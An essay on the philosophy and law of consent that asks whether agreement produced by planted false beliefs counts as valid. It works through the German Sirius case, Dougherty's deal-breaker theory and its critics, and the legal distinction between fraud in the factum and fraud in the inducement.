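# Can Induced Beliefs That Make a Harmful Outcome Feel Welcome Count as Consent?

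## What consent does, and how a planted belief can obtain it

Consent is an agreement by which a person releases someone else from a duty, so that an act that would have wronged the person no longer does. A surgeon's cut, for example, would be an assault if the patient had not consented to it. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether agreement still has this effect when another person has planted the belief behind it, especially when that belief makes a serious harm, even death, look welcome. The question now matters for AI systems too, because developers train many of them on people's approval. But it is older than these systems, and German law students usually meet it in a case from 1983.

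### The Sirius case

In the early 1970s, a man in his twenties met a slightly younger woman in a discotheque in southern Germany. He falsely claimed to be a naturopath, a university lecturer and a doctor of psychology. *Sirius, Katzenkönig und Co* (Reuß, 2017), a popular book on strange criminal cases, describes an intense but platonic friendship, carried on largely through hours-long telephone calls about psychology and philosophy. The regional court in Baden-Baden later found that he had become her teacher and adviser on every question in her life and that she trusted him blindly. In 1978 she moved into a flat he owned.

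He first used her trust to get money. According to the judgment, he decided to enrich himself once he saw that she believed him completely. He invented a monk who, he told her, could enter total meditation on her behalf and so enable her to live on after death on another celestial body. He said the monastery would need 30,000 Deutschmarks. She took out a bank loan and handed him a cheque, which he paid into his own account.

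In the second scheme, he claimed to come from Sirius and told her that she too could reach a higher stage of existence if she parted from her present body. According to Koch's summary for law students, *Grundfälle zur mittelbaren Täterschaft, § 25 I Alt. 2 StGB* (2008), a new body, that of an artist, was supposedly waiting for her in a hotel on Lake Geneva. He said she would still need money in her new life, and had her take out life insurance naming him as the sole beneficiary. On 1 January 1980, aged 29, she did what he had told her would release her from her body, but she survived.

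In November 1982 the Baden-Baden court sentenced him to seven years in prison for attempted murder, fraud and several lesser offences. On appeal in July 1983, the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest criminal court, held that he had attempted murder. Erkens (2009) explains in *Über Wesen und Grenze mittelbarer Täterschaft* that the court ruled this way because the woman knew of the danger but expected to go on living in an altered form.

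Few people who hear this story think she gave him permission to bring about her death, but it is harder to explain why she didn't. He did not force or threaten her. If a friend had asked her on New Year's Eve whether she was willing, she would presumably have said yes and meant it.

### How consent changes duties

The philosopher Tom Dougherty writes in his encyclopedia entry *Consent* (2021) that permissive consent "releases people from duties". This is easiest to understand in terms of rights, an approach that *Sex, Lies, and Consent* (Dougherty 2013) takes from Judith Jarvis Thomson's theory. Each person starts out with rights over their own body and property, which give everyone else a duty not to touch the body or damage the property. A person who consents waives some of these rights for particular people and particular acts. Someone who sits down in a hairdresser's chair lets the hairdresser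 touch her hair but not the rest of her, and does not let the man in the next chair touch her at all. She can usually withdraw her permission at any point, and the duty then returns.

A person's beliefs about an act also limit what that person permits. In one of Dougherty's examples, you offer to dye a friend's hair chestnut brown, hiding that the dye is pink, and the friend agrees. Whatever words the friend used to agree, you have permission to dye the hair chestnut but not pink.

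So a person can sincerely agree to something without releasing anyone from a duty. Philosophers call consent valid when it actually gives permission, and they usually set three conditions for it.

The person must be competent, which means able to take in the decision and weigh it. A small child can say yes to an operation without giving the surgeon permission. The person must also understand well enough what they are agreeing to, but they need not understand everything about it. A patient can validly consent to an anaesthetic with no idea how it works. And the person must be free from control by others. Threats are the clearest example of such control, and many writers add manipulation, which is influence that bypasses or misuses a person's judgement. Writers draw the lines between these conditions differently. Dougherty treats the agreement of a very drunk person as not freely given, where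 others would call the person temporarily incompetent.

German courts use a similar list to decide whether a wish to die was a person's own. In a ruling on assisted suicide, the Federal Court of Justice considered whether the person had the capacity to judge, whether anyone had used force, threats or deception, and whether the wish was firm and lasting (BGH, 2025).

The woman in the Sirius case had trained as an executive secretary and worked for a national newspaper, so it would be odd to call her incapable of making decisions. But she plainly didn't understand what would happen to her, since she thought she would wake up by a lake. It is harder to say whether she chose freely. Nobody threatened her, but she had spent years relying on one man's word for nearly everything, which looks like a kind of control.

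It matters which condition failed. If the only problem was that she misunderstood, her agreement would have been valid had he used the same methods with true statements. If the problem was his hold over her, true statements might not have helped.

Philosophers also disagree about what consent is. Heidi Hurd and Larry Alexander hold that it is a state of mind. Their view is appealing because my rights protect my will, so what I have decided ought to settle whether you wrong me. Alan Wertheimer and Joan McGregor hold that consent must be communicated. This is appealing because other people have to act on a permission, and they cannot act on a decision I have kept to myself. The two views give different answers when someone is silently willing, or says yes while inwardly refusing.

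Whether consent is a state of mind or a communication, the answer is much the same for a planted belief. The woman in the Sirius case had the state of mind and, as far as anyone can tell, would have put it into words. Dougherty makes a related point about the dye. Suppose the friend says "you may carry out your plans". Taken literally, those words cover the pink dye, because pink is what you are planning. So if consent is communication, we have to interpret the words by what the speaker intended to allow. Both views therefore depend on what was in the person's mind, and both need a further account of what happens when someone else put it there.

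### Wanting, approving, consenting, and doing without consent

It is easy to mistake something else for consent, particularly when the person seems happy.

A person can want something to happen without consenting to anyone doing it. Suppose a man wants his rotten garden shed gone and grumbles about it every weekend. If his neighbour pulls it down while he is at work, the neighbour has done what the man wanted but had no right to do it. Even someone who thinks consent is purely mental can accept this, because wanting a thing to happen is different from deciding to let a particular person do it.

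To approve of an outcome is to judge that it is good, and sincere approval is also called endorsement. A woman learns that her brother took her car without asking, to drive a friend to hospital, and she is glad he did. Her gladness may well make her unwilling to complain, but he still did not have her permission when he took the car.

People can consent to things they dislike. A patient may dread the dentist's drill but still tell the dentist to go ahead. Her consent permits the dentist to do something that would otherwise be an assault.

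Finally, an act is sometimes justified even though nobody consented to it. Suppose a passer-by smashes the window of a stranger's car to reach a baby in the heat. This infringes the owner's right, but the passer-by is justified in doing it. Dougherty notes that most theorists of rights accept such cases, while denying that a gain in overall welfare is always enough. They add that, because the owner's right was infringed, the passer-by owes the owner an apology and possibly the price of the glass. If the owner had consented by shouting "break it!" from across the road, the passer-by would have nothing to apologise for.

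This last distinction matters whenever someone wants to do something to another person and believes it is for the best. To justify it, they have to show that the benefit is real and large enough. With consent they don't have to show this, because people are free to agree to things that are bad for them. Consent is therefore very convenient to have, which is a reason to examine how it was obtained.

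### The pattern

The Sirius case has a structure that turns up in much less exotic places. Call the influencer A and the person influenced B.

1. A causes B to believe some claim, P.
2. P makes a harm, H, look good to B.
3. B agrees to H.
4. A relies on B's agreement.

In the Sirius case, P was the story about the new body and H was death. The woman was to carry out the act herself, so A did not need her permission to touch her. Her agreement mattered legally because German law does not punish suicide or encouraging someone else to commit it, so A would not have been guilty of killing her if the decision had truly been hers. The moral question is whether her agreement released him from his duty not to bring about her death.

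The first step covers more than lying. A belief counts as induced if A caused it deliberately or if it predictably resulted from what A did. A might be a lover, a sect, a hospital or a chatbot.

The second step can happen in two ways. P may keep B from seeing the harm as a harm, as with the woman who thought she was changing bodies. Or P may leave the harm visible but change how it compares with everything else. Koch describes a doctor who is having an affair with a patient's wife and falsely tells the patient that he has incurable cancer and will die in agony within weeks. The patient, as the doctor foresaw, takes his own life. He knew that he would die but did not know that he had every reason to live.

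Good doctors follow this pattern every day, so the pattern alone doesn't make consent suspect. A dentist tells a patient that she will lose a tooth without root-canal treatment. She believes it, the belief makes an unpleasant hour seem worthwhile, she agrees, and the dentist relies on her agreement. All four steps are present, and her consent is fully valid. The difference between the dentist and the man from Sirius must therefore lie in the details of those steps, which can vary in at least five ways.

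**Whether P is false.** The Sirius story was false and the dentist's warning is true. Many cases of influence fall between these two and involve no false statement. A son who mentions the cost of his mother's care at every visit may quote the figures correctly and still lead her to think that everyone would be better off without her.

**Whether P concerns facts or values.** Anyone could have checked whether an artist's body was waiting in a Swiss hotel, but there is no similar check for whether a life of dependence on others is worth living or whether sacrificing oneself for the group is noble. A planted value cannot be exposed as a lie, which is a problem for any view on which deception is what spoils consent. Real cases often mix the two. The woman was told where she would wake up and that her existence there would be a higher one.

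The cases differ in who benefits. The man stood to collect the insurance. The dentist earns a fee, but the patient keeps her tooth. A doctor who hides a grim prognosis so that a patient will agree to treatment may gain nothing and act entirely for the patient's sake. These motives may affect how badly A behaved without affecting whether B consented, because B's beliefs and agreement can be exactly the same whatever A's motive.

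Dougherty ties the strength of a right to how much it matters to us that nobody acts against our will in that area, which is why trespass on a body is worse than trespass on a lawn. One might conclude that consent to graver harms must meet a higher standard. The law sometimes goes further and withdraws the power to consent altogether. Erkens points out that German law does not accept consent to being killed by someone else, however free and well informed that consent is. An earnest request only reduces the killing to a lesser offence.

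**Whether anyone can reverse H.** The pattern occurs twice in the Sirius case, with the same two people and much the same beliefs. The first time, the harm was a debt of 30,000 marks, which a court could in principle order the man to repay. The second time, it would have been death. Consent is safe to give largely because it can be withdrawn, and withdrawing it achieves nothing once the harm is complete and permanent. A dead person also cannot find out the truth and object. The woman survived, and the judgment refers to her as "the witness". In its 2025 ruling, the BGH gave the irreversibility of suicide as one reason why courts must examine a mentally ill person's decision to die with particular care.

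## The view that any decisive deception undoes consent

The woman in the Sirius case gave no permission, and the simplest explanation is that she would have refused if she had known the truth. Dougherty defends a general version of this explanation in an argument about sex. The conclusion is much stricter than common opinion, since people forgive a good deal of lying in that context.

### The argument

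Dougherty supposes that most people think lying about one's hair colour, job or romantic intentions to get someone into bed is only a minor wrong. There is a short argument against this view.

1. It is seriously wrong to have sex with someone who has not validly consented.
2. Anyone who deceives another person into sex has sex with someone who has not validly consented.
3. So it is seriously wrong to deceive someone into sex.

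Dougherty uses the phrase "deceive someone into sex" in a narrow sense. The deception must concern the encounter itself and hide a deal-breaker, a feature of the act that would make the person refuse if they knew of it. Suppose a man pretends to admire a stranger's umbrella to start a conversation, and the two later sleep together. He has not deceived her into sex unless knowing that he was pretending would have changed her mind when she was deciding whether to sleep with him. The charge of serious wrongdoing also applies only to culpable deceivers, meaning people who deceive on purpose, foresee that they will deceive, or recklessly risk it.

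The first premise follows from Dougherty's claim that a right is stronger the more it matters to us, since few things matter more to people than control over who has sex with them. Dougherty argues that the wrong does not lie in the harm, using the example of a carer who has sex with a comatose patient, leaves no injury and makes sure that nobody ever finds out. The carer has done something terrible even though the patient suffers nothing that she could notice.

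The second premise is the controversial one. Nearly everyone agrees that permission to dye hair chestnut does not cover pink dye, and that a man who impersonates a woman's husband does not have her consent to sex. They are more reluctant to say the same about lies concerning jobs and pets. In Dougherty's example, Victoria is a hippie who wants to sleep only with people who share her love of nature and peace. Chloe has been a soldier and likes animals "only to eat or to hunt", but she tells Victoria that she was in a war zone as a humanitarian and loves petting animals. They spend the night together.

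Anyone who says that Victoria consented has to separate the core features of sex, such as who the other person is, from peripheral ones, such as what that person does for a living. Dougherty thinks nobody may draw that line on Victoria's behalf. It is up to her whether a lover's military record matters, just as it is up to her whether to have sex at all. An outsider who calls the record trivial is judging her by the outsider's own idea of what sex is for. If each person draws the line for herself, the obvious way to find Victoria's core features is to ask which ones were deal-breakers, meaning that they would have changed her decision.

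On this view, it doesn't matter if others think the concealed feature is a silly thing to care about. Dougherty accepts this even when the person's reasons are ugly. He holds that a racist who sleeps only with people of his own race has consented only to sex with them, because consent requires us to respect people's wills as they are.

A second argument leaves sex aside. Suppose you loathe Chihuahuas. Aisha asks to let her dog into your flat and tells you it is a Great Dane, when it is really a Chihuahua, so you give her your key. She can't defend herself by saying that you agreed to admit her dog. If you had told her "no Chihuahuas", she would plainly have lacked permission, and the same is true if you had said nothing but she knew how you felt. If she only suspected that you might refuse, and lied in case you did, she still lied to prevent your refusal, and the lie did prevent it.

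A third argument, which the other two do not depend on, starts from what Dougherty calls the Intentions Thesis, the theory that we waive the rights we intend to waive. Intentions have unspoken limits. Someone who sets out to buy a puppy does not intend to buy a rabid one, even if she never thinks about rabies. In the same way, a permission covers an act only if the person giving it would still allow the act if she knew all of its features.

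The theory has an odd result, which Dougherty accepts. Courtney lets Candace store some antique skis in her basement. Neither of them knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin, and Courtney would have refused if she had known. On the Intentions Thesis, Courtney did not validly consent. Candace has a full excuse, since she could not have known, but whether Courtney consented depends on Courtney, not on what Candace knew.

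### A harm made welcome by a false belief

The Sirius case fits the argument well. The woman agreed to leave one body and wake up in another. The man hid from her that the act would simply end her life. This was a feature of the act itself, and she would have refused if she had known. Her credulity does not make his conduct less wrong. As Dougherty says of a swindler running a Ponzi scheme, he acts just as badly towards victims who wanted to believe him as towards the rest.

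Koch's example of the doctor who invents a terminal cancer is harder to classify. The patient knew that he would die, and the lie about his health was decisive, but it is unclear whether the lie concerned the act. One could say that it did, because he thought he was cutting short a few weeks of agony when he was in fact ending a healthy life. One could also say that the act was dying and that his prognosis was part of the circumstances. Dougherty never has to choose between these descriptions, because the other person is always part of a sexual encounter, so a lie about that person's job or feelings counts as a lie about the encounter. Other harms have no similar feature that settles whether a lie concerns the act.

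A climber's friend wants him to join a dangerous expedition and falsely tells him that his girlfriend has left him. Everything the climber hears about the mountain is true, but he would have stayed at home if he had known the truth about her. If "leaving behind a woman who loves him" is a feature of the expedition, then every decisive lie concerns the act, and Dougherty's requirement excludes nothing. If it is not a feature, the argument does not cover lies that work by making a person's life seem less worth protecting, which are among the cruellest ways to get someone to agree to a harm.

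Dougherty raises the same difficulty about sex in a later handbook chapter, *Deception and Consent*. We could describe an act as sex or as sex with a married man, and the chapter reports no principled way to decide how much the description should include. The broad reading fits the original argument better, because the Intentions Thesis excludes an act if the person objects to any feature of it. But on that reading, the argument applies to all decisive deception.

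The deal-breaker test can also miss cases where one person has strongly shaped another's wishes. If the man from Sirius had made the woman so devoted to him that she would have gone ahead just because he wished it, even after learning that no new body existed, his story would have hidden no deal-breaker. Her consent would then pass the test. To judge such a case, we have to ask how she came to want to go ahead.

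### What the agreement covered

Tilton and Ichikawa (2021) offer a rival explanation in *Not What I Agreed To*. In one of their examples, Evelyn agrees to sex with Bryson using a condom, and he secretly removes it. On their view, her consent to sex with a condom was valid, but she never consented to sex without one. Bryson's lie was only the means he used to violate her consent. He would still have violated it if he had been sincere at first and changed his mind later, but not if he had lied and then relented and kept the condom on.

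This is closer to Dougherty's view than it sounds, because Dougherty also says that the friend permitted chestnut dye and not pink. They differ over what sets the terms of an agreement. For Dougherty, the terms exclude everything the person would refuse, whether or not she has mentioned it. For Tilton and Ichikawa, the conditions she makes clear set the terms, and social convention fills in the rest. A woman who hands her partner a condom makes her consent conditional on his wearing it, because everyone understands the gesture, but if she hands him a stormtrooper helmet, her consent does not depend on his wearing it unless she says so.

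The two explanations differ on several cases. Caroline thought Shondra's daughter's art show was stupid but tells Shondra that she enjoyed it, and Shondra would not have slept with her otherwise. On Dougherty's view, Shondra did not consent. Tilton and Ichikawa say that she did, since nobody takes a "yes" to depend on the honesty of earlier compliments. They also say that the partner of Laura, a trans woman, consents even though he does not know that she is trans and would have refused if he had. They concede that under some communities' conventions, a "yes" could exclude her by default. They condemn such conventions, but on their theory even bad conventions determine what people agree to.

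The answers are reversed if Evelyn discovers what Bryson did and doesn't mind. The missing condom was then not a deal-breaker for her, so her consent is valid by Dougherty's test. Tilton and Ichikawa say that Bryson violated her consent anyway. They seem right, because she never agreed to sex without a condom, even though she would have. Bryson is like the neighbour who pulls down an unwanted shed without asking.

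Tilton and Ichikawa's explanation, however, leaves a large gap in cases of serious harm. It handles the Sirius case, because the woman agreed to a move and would have died instead. But it does not cover Koch's patient, who agreed to die and did. Likewise, a patient who lets a surgeon remove a healthy organ because he told her it was diseased gets the operation she agreed to. In a footnote, they concede that a patient who agrees to invasive surgery because of a lie that she needs it has plausibly not given valid consent. They could perhaps say that, by convention, patients agree only to surgery they need, but they treat the case as a different kind of failure and do not explain it. Dougherty's view covers it, at least on the broad reading.

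Tilton and Ichikawa also argue directly against the deal-breaker test. Chet wants to sleep only with natural blondes, and Shannon is one. Half the blonde women at the party where they meet dye their hair. If Chet had known this, he might well have suspected Shannon and declined. Under the test, then, his not knowing a true but misleading fact about other people's hair appears to void his consent. They borrow another case from the philosopher Hallie Liberto. A woman has sex knowing there is a small chance of pregnancy, and she becomes pregnant. She accepted that risk, though she would have refused had she known she would become pregnant.

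In a note to *Deception and Consent*, Dougherty replies that the question of what the person would have done is "a flawed rule of thumb", and that what matters is what her will excludes. Chet's will excludes dyed hair but does not cover statistics, and the woman's will allowed for the risk. The reply works less well for Janet, who would refuse a registered Republican. She meets Ted, who shares her politics and registered only to vote for the most liberal candidate in Republican primaries. She may never have thought about such a person, in which case there may be no answer to whether her will excludes him. That vagueness is a problem for a theory of dating, but it matters less in the Sirius case, where the woman's will clearly excluded simply being dead.

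### Strong and weak deal-breakers

Manson (2017), in *How not to think about the ethics of deceiving into sex*, objects that Dougherty treats all deal-breakers alike. Suppose a woman does not want to sleep with older men, and a witty, attractive man dyes his hair to look younger. She would have refused if she had known his age, but she would have agreed if her mood or circumstances had been slightly different. Now suppose a devout woman would rather die than sleep with someone outside her religion, and her lover lies about his faith. Almost nothing could have brought her to agree knowingly. Manson suggests that deception undermines consent only when the deal-breaker is strong, as hers is. Most people care more about a partner's identity than about his job, so common opinion about these deceptions would be roughly right, and nobody would have to rank these features on anyone else's behalf.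 Manson does not say where the threshold lies, and he claims only that Dougherty has failed to refute this graded view.

Bromwich and Millum (2018) give the best reply in *Lies, Control, and Consent*. They imagine a woman who will not sleep with married men. The morning after, the man who lied to her points out that in a slightly different life she would not have cared. She would naturally answer, they write, "But you deceived me into sex in this world!" His lie settled her decision, even if it barely tipped it. Threats do vary in strength, but we measure them by what the actual person could reasonably resist, not by what she would have done in some other life.

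The graded view looks worse when the harm is serious. Suppose a doctor falsely tells two healthy patients that they have cancer. One loves his life, while the other is depressed and already half inclined to end his. The lie only tips the balance for the depressed man, so on Manson's scale it conceals a weak deal-breaker, and his consent may still be valid. It would then be easiest for a deceiver to get valid consent from the people who most need protection.

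Manson's other main objection is about regret. A woman has a one-night stand with a man she judges handsome but probably shallow. After a few more dates she realises that he may be "the one", with whom she would have wanted a long courtship. If she had known this, she would have said no that night. The Intentions Thesis implies that she did not validly consent and that he wronged her, though blamelessly. Manson finds this incredible. He thinks Dougherty moves without justification from the plausible idea that our choices are ours to make to the much stronger idea that we permit only what we would permit if we knew everything relevant.

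The objection succeeds against the Intentions Thesis, but it does not show that consent obtained by lying is valid, because nobody deceived this woman. Bromwich and Millum raise the same objection, yet they hold that a lie about a deal-breaker invalidates consent because the liar controls the decision. The argument about Aisha's dog does not depend on the Intentions Thesis either.

Manson has a separate answer to that argument. A woman leaves out winter clothes under a sign saying "Free clothes for the homeless", and a man with a home takes them. He wrongs her, because she gave permission only to people of a certain type. Now suppose she leaves the clothes with a note for Bob, an unkempt man she often sees wandering about at night. Bob turns out to be a well-paid professor of logic. He does nothing wrong by taking the clothes, because she gave them to him in particular, even though she did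 so on a false assumption. Manson thinks consent to sex is usually like the permission she gives Bob.

But Bob did not cause her mistake. If he had dressed in rags and slept in her doorway to get the clothes, few people would say that he had her permission. The distinction between permitting Bob and permitting the homeless is sound, and it explains why an honest recipient may rely on a mistaken gift, but it gives no reason to protect someone who caused the mistake in the same way.

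### Lies that seem to leave consent standing

In *Consent and Deception*, Jubb (2017) worries that Dougherty's principle condemns far too much ordinary insincerity. Most of his examples are not about sex. A landlord insists that his tenants sing in the shower every morning, and a tenant falsely promises to do so. Another tenant will rent only a home where no child has ever lived, and the landlord lies about it. Someone hides a loss of faith from relatives who would otherwise stop inviting him to family occasions. Each lie conceals a deal-breaker, but Jubb sees no serious wrong in any of them, and they are clearly unlike a lie about whether one owns the flat.

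Jubb concludes that Dougherty faces a dilemma. If consent requires agreement to every detail that matters to a person, deception destroys it, but then people seem able to give permission with less than full consent. If consent requires less, it can survive deception. Jubb would rather ask which interests are typically at stake. Tenants have an interest in privacy, so they may lie about singing. People looking for a partner have an interest in being esteemed, and a little dishonesty may protect it.

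Dougherty's best reply is to grant that the landlord never consented to a silent tenant, but deny that this makes the lie a serious wrong. How wrong it is to act without consent depends on how strong the right is, and a landlord's right to a musical tenant is very weak. The premise that acting without consent is seriously wrong applied only to sex. In *Deception and Consent* Dougherty concedes more. When people bargain over property, a buyer may play down her interest and a seller may mislead her about the lowest price he would take, and the agreement is still valid. Conventions about property may explain why. Dougherty thus retreats from applying the deal-breaker test everywhere, though he had already said in the 2013 article that we are unwilling to give up protection of our bodies for smoother cooperation.

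Jubb's examples are much less persuasive when the harm is death or injury, because the right is then at its strongest and there is no custom of tolerating lies in such cases. His own standard would not excuse Koch's doctor either, since telling a healthy man that he is dying serves nobody's interest in privacy or esteem.

Jubb also offers other explanations of a case that Dougherty relies on. In *The Three Musketeers*, D'Artagnan sleeps with Milady in the dark by posing as her lover. Jubb says he endangers her relationship, exploits its exclusivity and makes her break a promise, all of which is wrong whether or not she consented. But these explanations do not apply to another of Dougherty's cases, from Faulkner's *As I Lay Dying*. Dewey Dell goes to a physician's office for an abortion, and the assistant tells her that sex with him is the procedure. He does not impersonate anyone or make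 her break a promise. The natural explanation of why he wronged her is that she did not consent to the sex.

### Dougherty's change of mind

Dougherty later moved away from the deal-breaker account. In *The Scope of Consent*, Dougherty (2021) argues that the range of acts a person permits depends on evidence about how to interpret their consent. Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, writes that the book "disavows and replaces" the earlier treatment. Woodard illustrates one reason for the change in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*. She tells a friend to bring his dog to her summer house, believing that it is a golden retriever and privately not wanting a Labrador, but the dog is a Labrador. Intuitively, she has still permitted him to bring it, because the public meaning of what she said overrides her private intention.

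Under the new rule, which Dougherty calls the Due Diligence Principle, a person's consent covers an act if the evidence sufficiently supports interpreting the consent as meant to apply to that act. The evidence includes whatever the other party has a duty to find out. The rule is based on the idea that consent lets us justify to people what we do to them. Courtney's agreement now seems to cover Stalin's skis, since nothing Candace knew or should have discovered suggested otherwise.

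Under this principle, whether there is consent depends partly on what the recipient knows, which counts against deceivers. The man from Sirius knew that the woman meant to permit a passage to a new body, because he had given her the idea, so he could not honestly read her agreement as permission to bring about her death. Aisha likewise knows which dog you think you are letting in.

The reviewers Ichikawa and Woodard also object to Dougherty's principle. Ichikawa imagines a patient who agrees to a biopsy in faltering English, leaving the doctor unsure whether the patient has understood. Under Dougherty's principle, the consent doesn't cover the biopsy until the doctor has better evidence. If the doctor got that evidence by studying how the patient usually talks, the consent would then cover the biopsy even though the patient had done nothing more. Ichikawa thinks it more natural to say that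 the patient consented all along and that the doctor has a separate duty to check. Woodard doubts that people in a real dispute could agree on what evidence it is reasonable to count. Both objections are about uncertainty, but someone who has planted a belief in another person is seldom uncertain about what that person means.

Koch's patient is still a problem for the new principle. The doctor has excellent evidence that the patient means to die, and equally good evidence that he means to only because he thinks he has weeks to live. Whether his agreement covers his death still depends on whether the death of a healthy man is the act he agreed to.

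## The view that only some false beliefs undo consent

Courts have long taken the narrower view that a false belief undoes consent only when it is about the act itself. People who understand an act but agree to it for a false reason have still consented, even if someone else supplied the reason. On this view, Koch's patient consented to his death, because he understood that he would die and was wrong only about his reasons for agreeing.

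Lawyers in common-law countries call a lie about the act itself fraud in the factum, and a lie about the reasons for agreeing to it fraud in the inducement. The classic English case is *R v Clarence* (1888). Clarence knew that he had gonorrhoea, hid it from his wife, had sex with her and infected her. Most of the judges voted to quash his convictions. One of them, James Fitzjames Stephen, wrote that fraud destroys consent to sex only if it is about the nature of the act or who is performing it.

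One argument for such a rule is that it is easier for courts to apply. A court can usually find out what someone thought was happening, but people often agree to something for several reasons and could not say which one was decisive. The rule also respects adults' decisions. Someone who knows what he is agreeing to has still made a decision even if he is mistaken about something else, and most decisions rest on at least one mistake.

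But the rule can be very harsh. In *Boro v Superior Court*, a 1985 California case, a man telephoned a woman, called himself Dr Stevens and told her that a blood test had revealed a dangerous and perhaps fatal disease. He said she could be treated either by painful and expensive surgery or by having sex with a donor who carried a serum. She chose the donor, who was the caller himself. The court held that this was not rape, because she knew she was having sex and was wrong only about why she needed to. The lie was much like the one that killed Koch's patient. California's legislature later created a separate offence for such cases.

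English judges have since softened the rule by describing the act differently. In *R v Dica* (2004), a man who knew he had HIV had unprotected sex with two women. The Court of Appeal held that if he had hidden his infection from them, they had consented to the sex but not to the risk of infection. On that description, Mrs Clarence did not consent to catching gonorrhoea either. The old rule thus has the same problem as Dougherty's theory, because its result depends on how we describe the act.

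In *Harm to Self* (1986), the American philosopher Joel Feinberg held that adults may harm themselves, or let others harm them, provided that they choose to do so voluntarily. But choices can be more or less voluntary, and false beliefs make them less so, as threats and drunkenness do. Since hardly any choice is perfectly voluntary, Feinberg asked whether a choice is voluntary enough, and he set a higher standard for harms that are larger or harder to reverse. On this view, the same lie might invalidate a person's consent to an amputation but not to a haircut.

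Death is as large and irreversible as harms get, so Koch's patient would probably fail Feinberg's test even though he understood the act. The approach also avoids the odd result of Manson's scale, which least protected people already half inclined to die. But it gives no way to measure how much a particular lie reduces voluntariness. And if we look only at the patient's beliefs, his choice is as voluntary when the doctor lies as when the doctor honestly misreads a scan, though many people will feel that those two cases differ.

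### Mistakes and lies

Bromwich and Millum build their account on that difference. They first argue that innocent mistakes cannot undo consent as easily as Dougherty's original theory implied. When a patient seems confused after a head injury, the doctor has to check that he can still make decisions, even if this takes hours and costs money, because there is a real chance that he can't. Two near strangers, Owen and Riya, might be at the end of a successful first date. Some fact about one of them would very probably put the other off, such as a vote in the last election or an insult used at school. If any such fact voids consent, they have good reason to suspect that theirs is void, so they would have to spend an hour or so going through possible objections or go home.

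A footnote adds a puzzle, which the paper credits to an anonymous referee. Riya might refuse Owen if she learned what he watches on television, but agree again if she also learned that he always stands up to bullies. She would then agree if she knew neither fact or both, so it is hard to see why the answer she would give knowing only one should settle whether she consented.

According to Bromwich and Millum, Dougherty failed to distinguish what a person has to understand from what the other party has to disclose. They argue that lies undermine consent by violating the requirements on disclosure. In their example, Yadira wants fifty dollars from Dashawn. She could threaten to post intimate pictures of him online, or, knowing that he worries about refugees, she could pretend to be collecting for refugee children and keep the money. Either way, she controls his decision, and she has no more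 right to deceive him than to threaten him. On their account, a lie invalidates consent when it hides a fact that would have changed the person's decision and the liar has reason to think so. Candace knew no more than Courtney about Stalin's skis, so on this account she could not have used that fact to control Courtney's decision, and Courtney's consent was valid.

Dashawn knows that he is handing over fifty dollars and is wrong only about where the money will go. Under the old legal rule, that kind of error would not undo his consent. So on this account, innocent mistakes undo consent much less often than on Dougherty's, but lies undo it nearly as often. Bromwich and Millum limit their conclusion to lies about the act that needs consent. Their explanation seems to apply to other lies too, since a doctor who makes up a cancer diagnosis controls the patient's decision at least as fully as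 Yadira controls Dashawn's.

Taylor (2024) makes a similar argument about autonomy in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*. For Taylor, a person acts autonomously if she directs herself. In one example, Seamus grew up in Scotland and knows raccoons only from cartoons, so he thinks they are about the size of chipmunks. When he first sees ordinary raccoons in America, he calls the police in alarm to report monsters. He would not have called if he had known how big raccoons are. Many philosophers would say that his mistake made the call less than fully autonomous. Taylor replies that whether Seamus directed himself depends on facts about Seamus, not facts about raccoons.

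One might object that facts about the world do determine whether people succeed in what they set out to do, just as the target's position determines whether an archer hits it. Taylor can accept this by distinguishing an attempt from its success. Seamus fully directed his attempt to report monsters, but it failed because there weren't any.

Being lied to is different. Taylor compares three doctors who prescribe the same blood-pressure drug to a man who refuses any drug with sexual side effects. One doctor knows the drug has them and denies it so that he will take it. Another believes it has none. The third knows that the printed list of side effects is incomplete but is too lazy to say so, and doesn't care whether he takes the drug. Only the first doctor usurps the patient's autonomy, because only she has decided what he will do and lies to make him do it.

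Taylor also thinks that consent requires more knowledge than autonomy does. A woman who believes that nobody should ever deliberately break human skin agrees to a biopsy, thinking that it involves a tube down the throat. Her doctor, unaware of her mistake, cuts her open. She made her own decision but did not consent to the incision. But someone who agrees to date Jill without knowing that Jack is available does consent to dating Jill, even if Jenny lied about Jack to bring this about. In the case where Jenny lied, though, Taylor denies that the consent has any authority.

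These arguments suggest a better narrow rule than the old one. A mistake about the act undoes consent no matter who caused it, while a mistaken reason for agreeing does so only if someone deliberately caused the mistake to get the agreement. German courts and scholars have argued for forty years over cases that test this rule.

### Three German cases

Under German law, a person can commit a crime through someone else who doesn't realise what is going on. In Koch's standard example, a doctor kills a patient by handing an unsuspecting nurse a syringe that contains poison instead of a painkiller. The person who acts can also be the victim, as when someone kills a man by telling him that a high-voltage line is switched off and encouraging him to touch it.

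If the victim knows that he is killing himself, the deceiver may go unpunished, because German law does not punish encouraging a suicide. Erkens calls this "all or nothing", because the deceiver is either convicted of killing or not convicted for the death.

The woman in the Sirius case resembles the man at the power line. The Federal Court of Justice treated her as the deceiver's tool against herself because she expected to go on living on earth. Her error was about the act, since she believed it would leave her alive in Switzerland the next day.

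The patient with the invented cancer would have said yes to the same question. Koch therefore classes his mistake as an error of motive and concludes, with some discomfort, that the doctor is not guilty of killing him. Koch argues that the doctor did not control the suicide, that the patient remained free to decide, and that fatal diagnoses do not usually lead people to kill themselves. This last point is not very persuasive, because the doctor foresaw how this particular patient would react, and someone can control an unusual person by knowing what is unusual about him.

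The third case reached the Federal Court of Justice in December 1985. A woman had been having an affair for most of her marriage. Her husband knew and had become depressed, but he loved her too much to leave. She came to regard him as a "disruptive factor" and mixed poison into a bottle of liqueur. Late one evening she collected him from work and proposed that, after all their suffering, they should die together at once. He agreed, saying "Then we will stay together for ever." They drove to a lonely spot, where he drank but she did not. When he realised that she was not going to drink, he drank again, and he died that night.

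He too knew that he was killing himself, but he was mistaken about what his wife intended. His second drink is poor evidence that he would have died without her promise, because the first already contained a lethal dose.

Taylor's distinctions surprisingly separate these last two cases. The patient was mistaken about the alternative to dying, which he thought was a few weeks of agony. On Taylor's account, ignorance of alternatives does not undo consent, so the patient consented, but without authority, because the doctor had taken over his decision. The husband's mistake looks more like Courtney's about the skis. Dying together is a relation between his death and his wife's, and Taylor holds that a person who is ignorant of a decisive relational fact has not consented at all. The deceiver lacks permission in both cases, but the example is a reason not to rely heavily on how we describe a mistake.

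### Valid consent or a valid excuse

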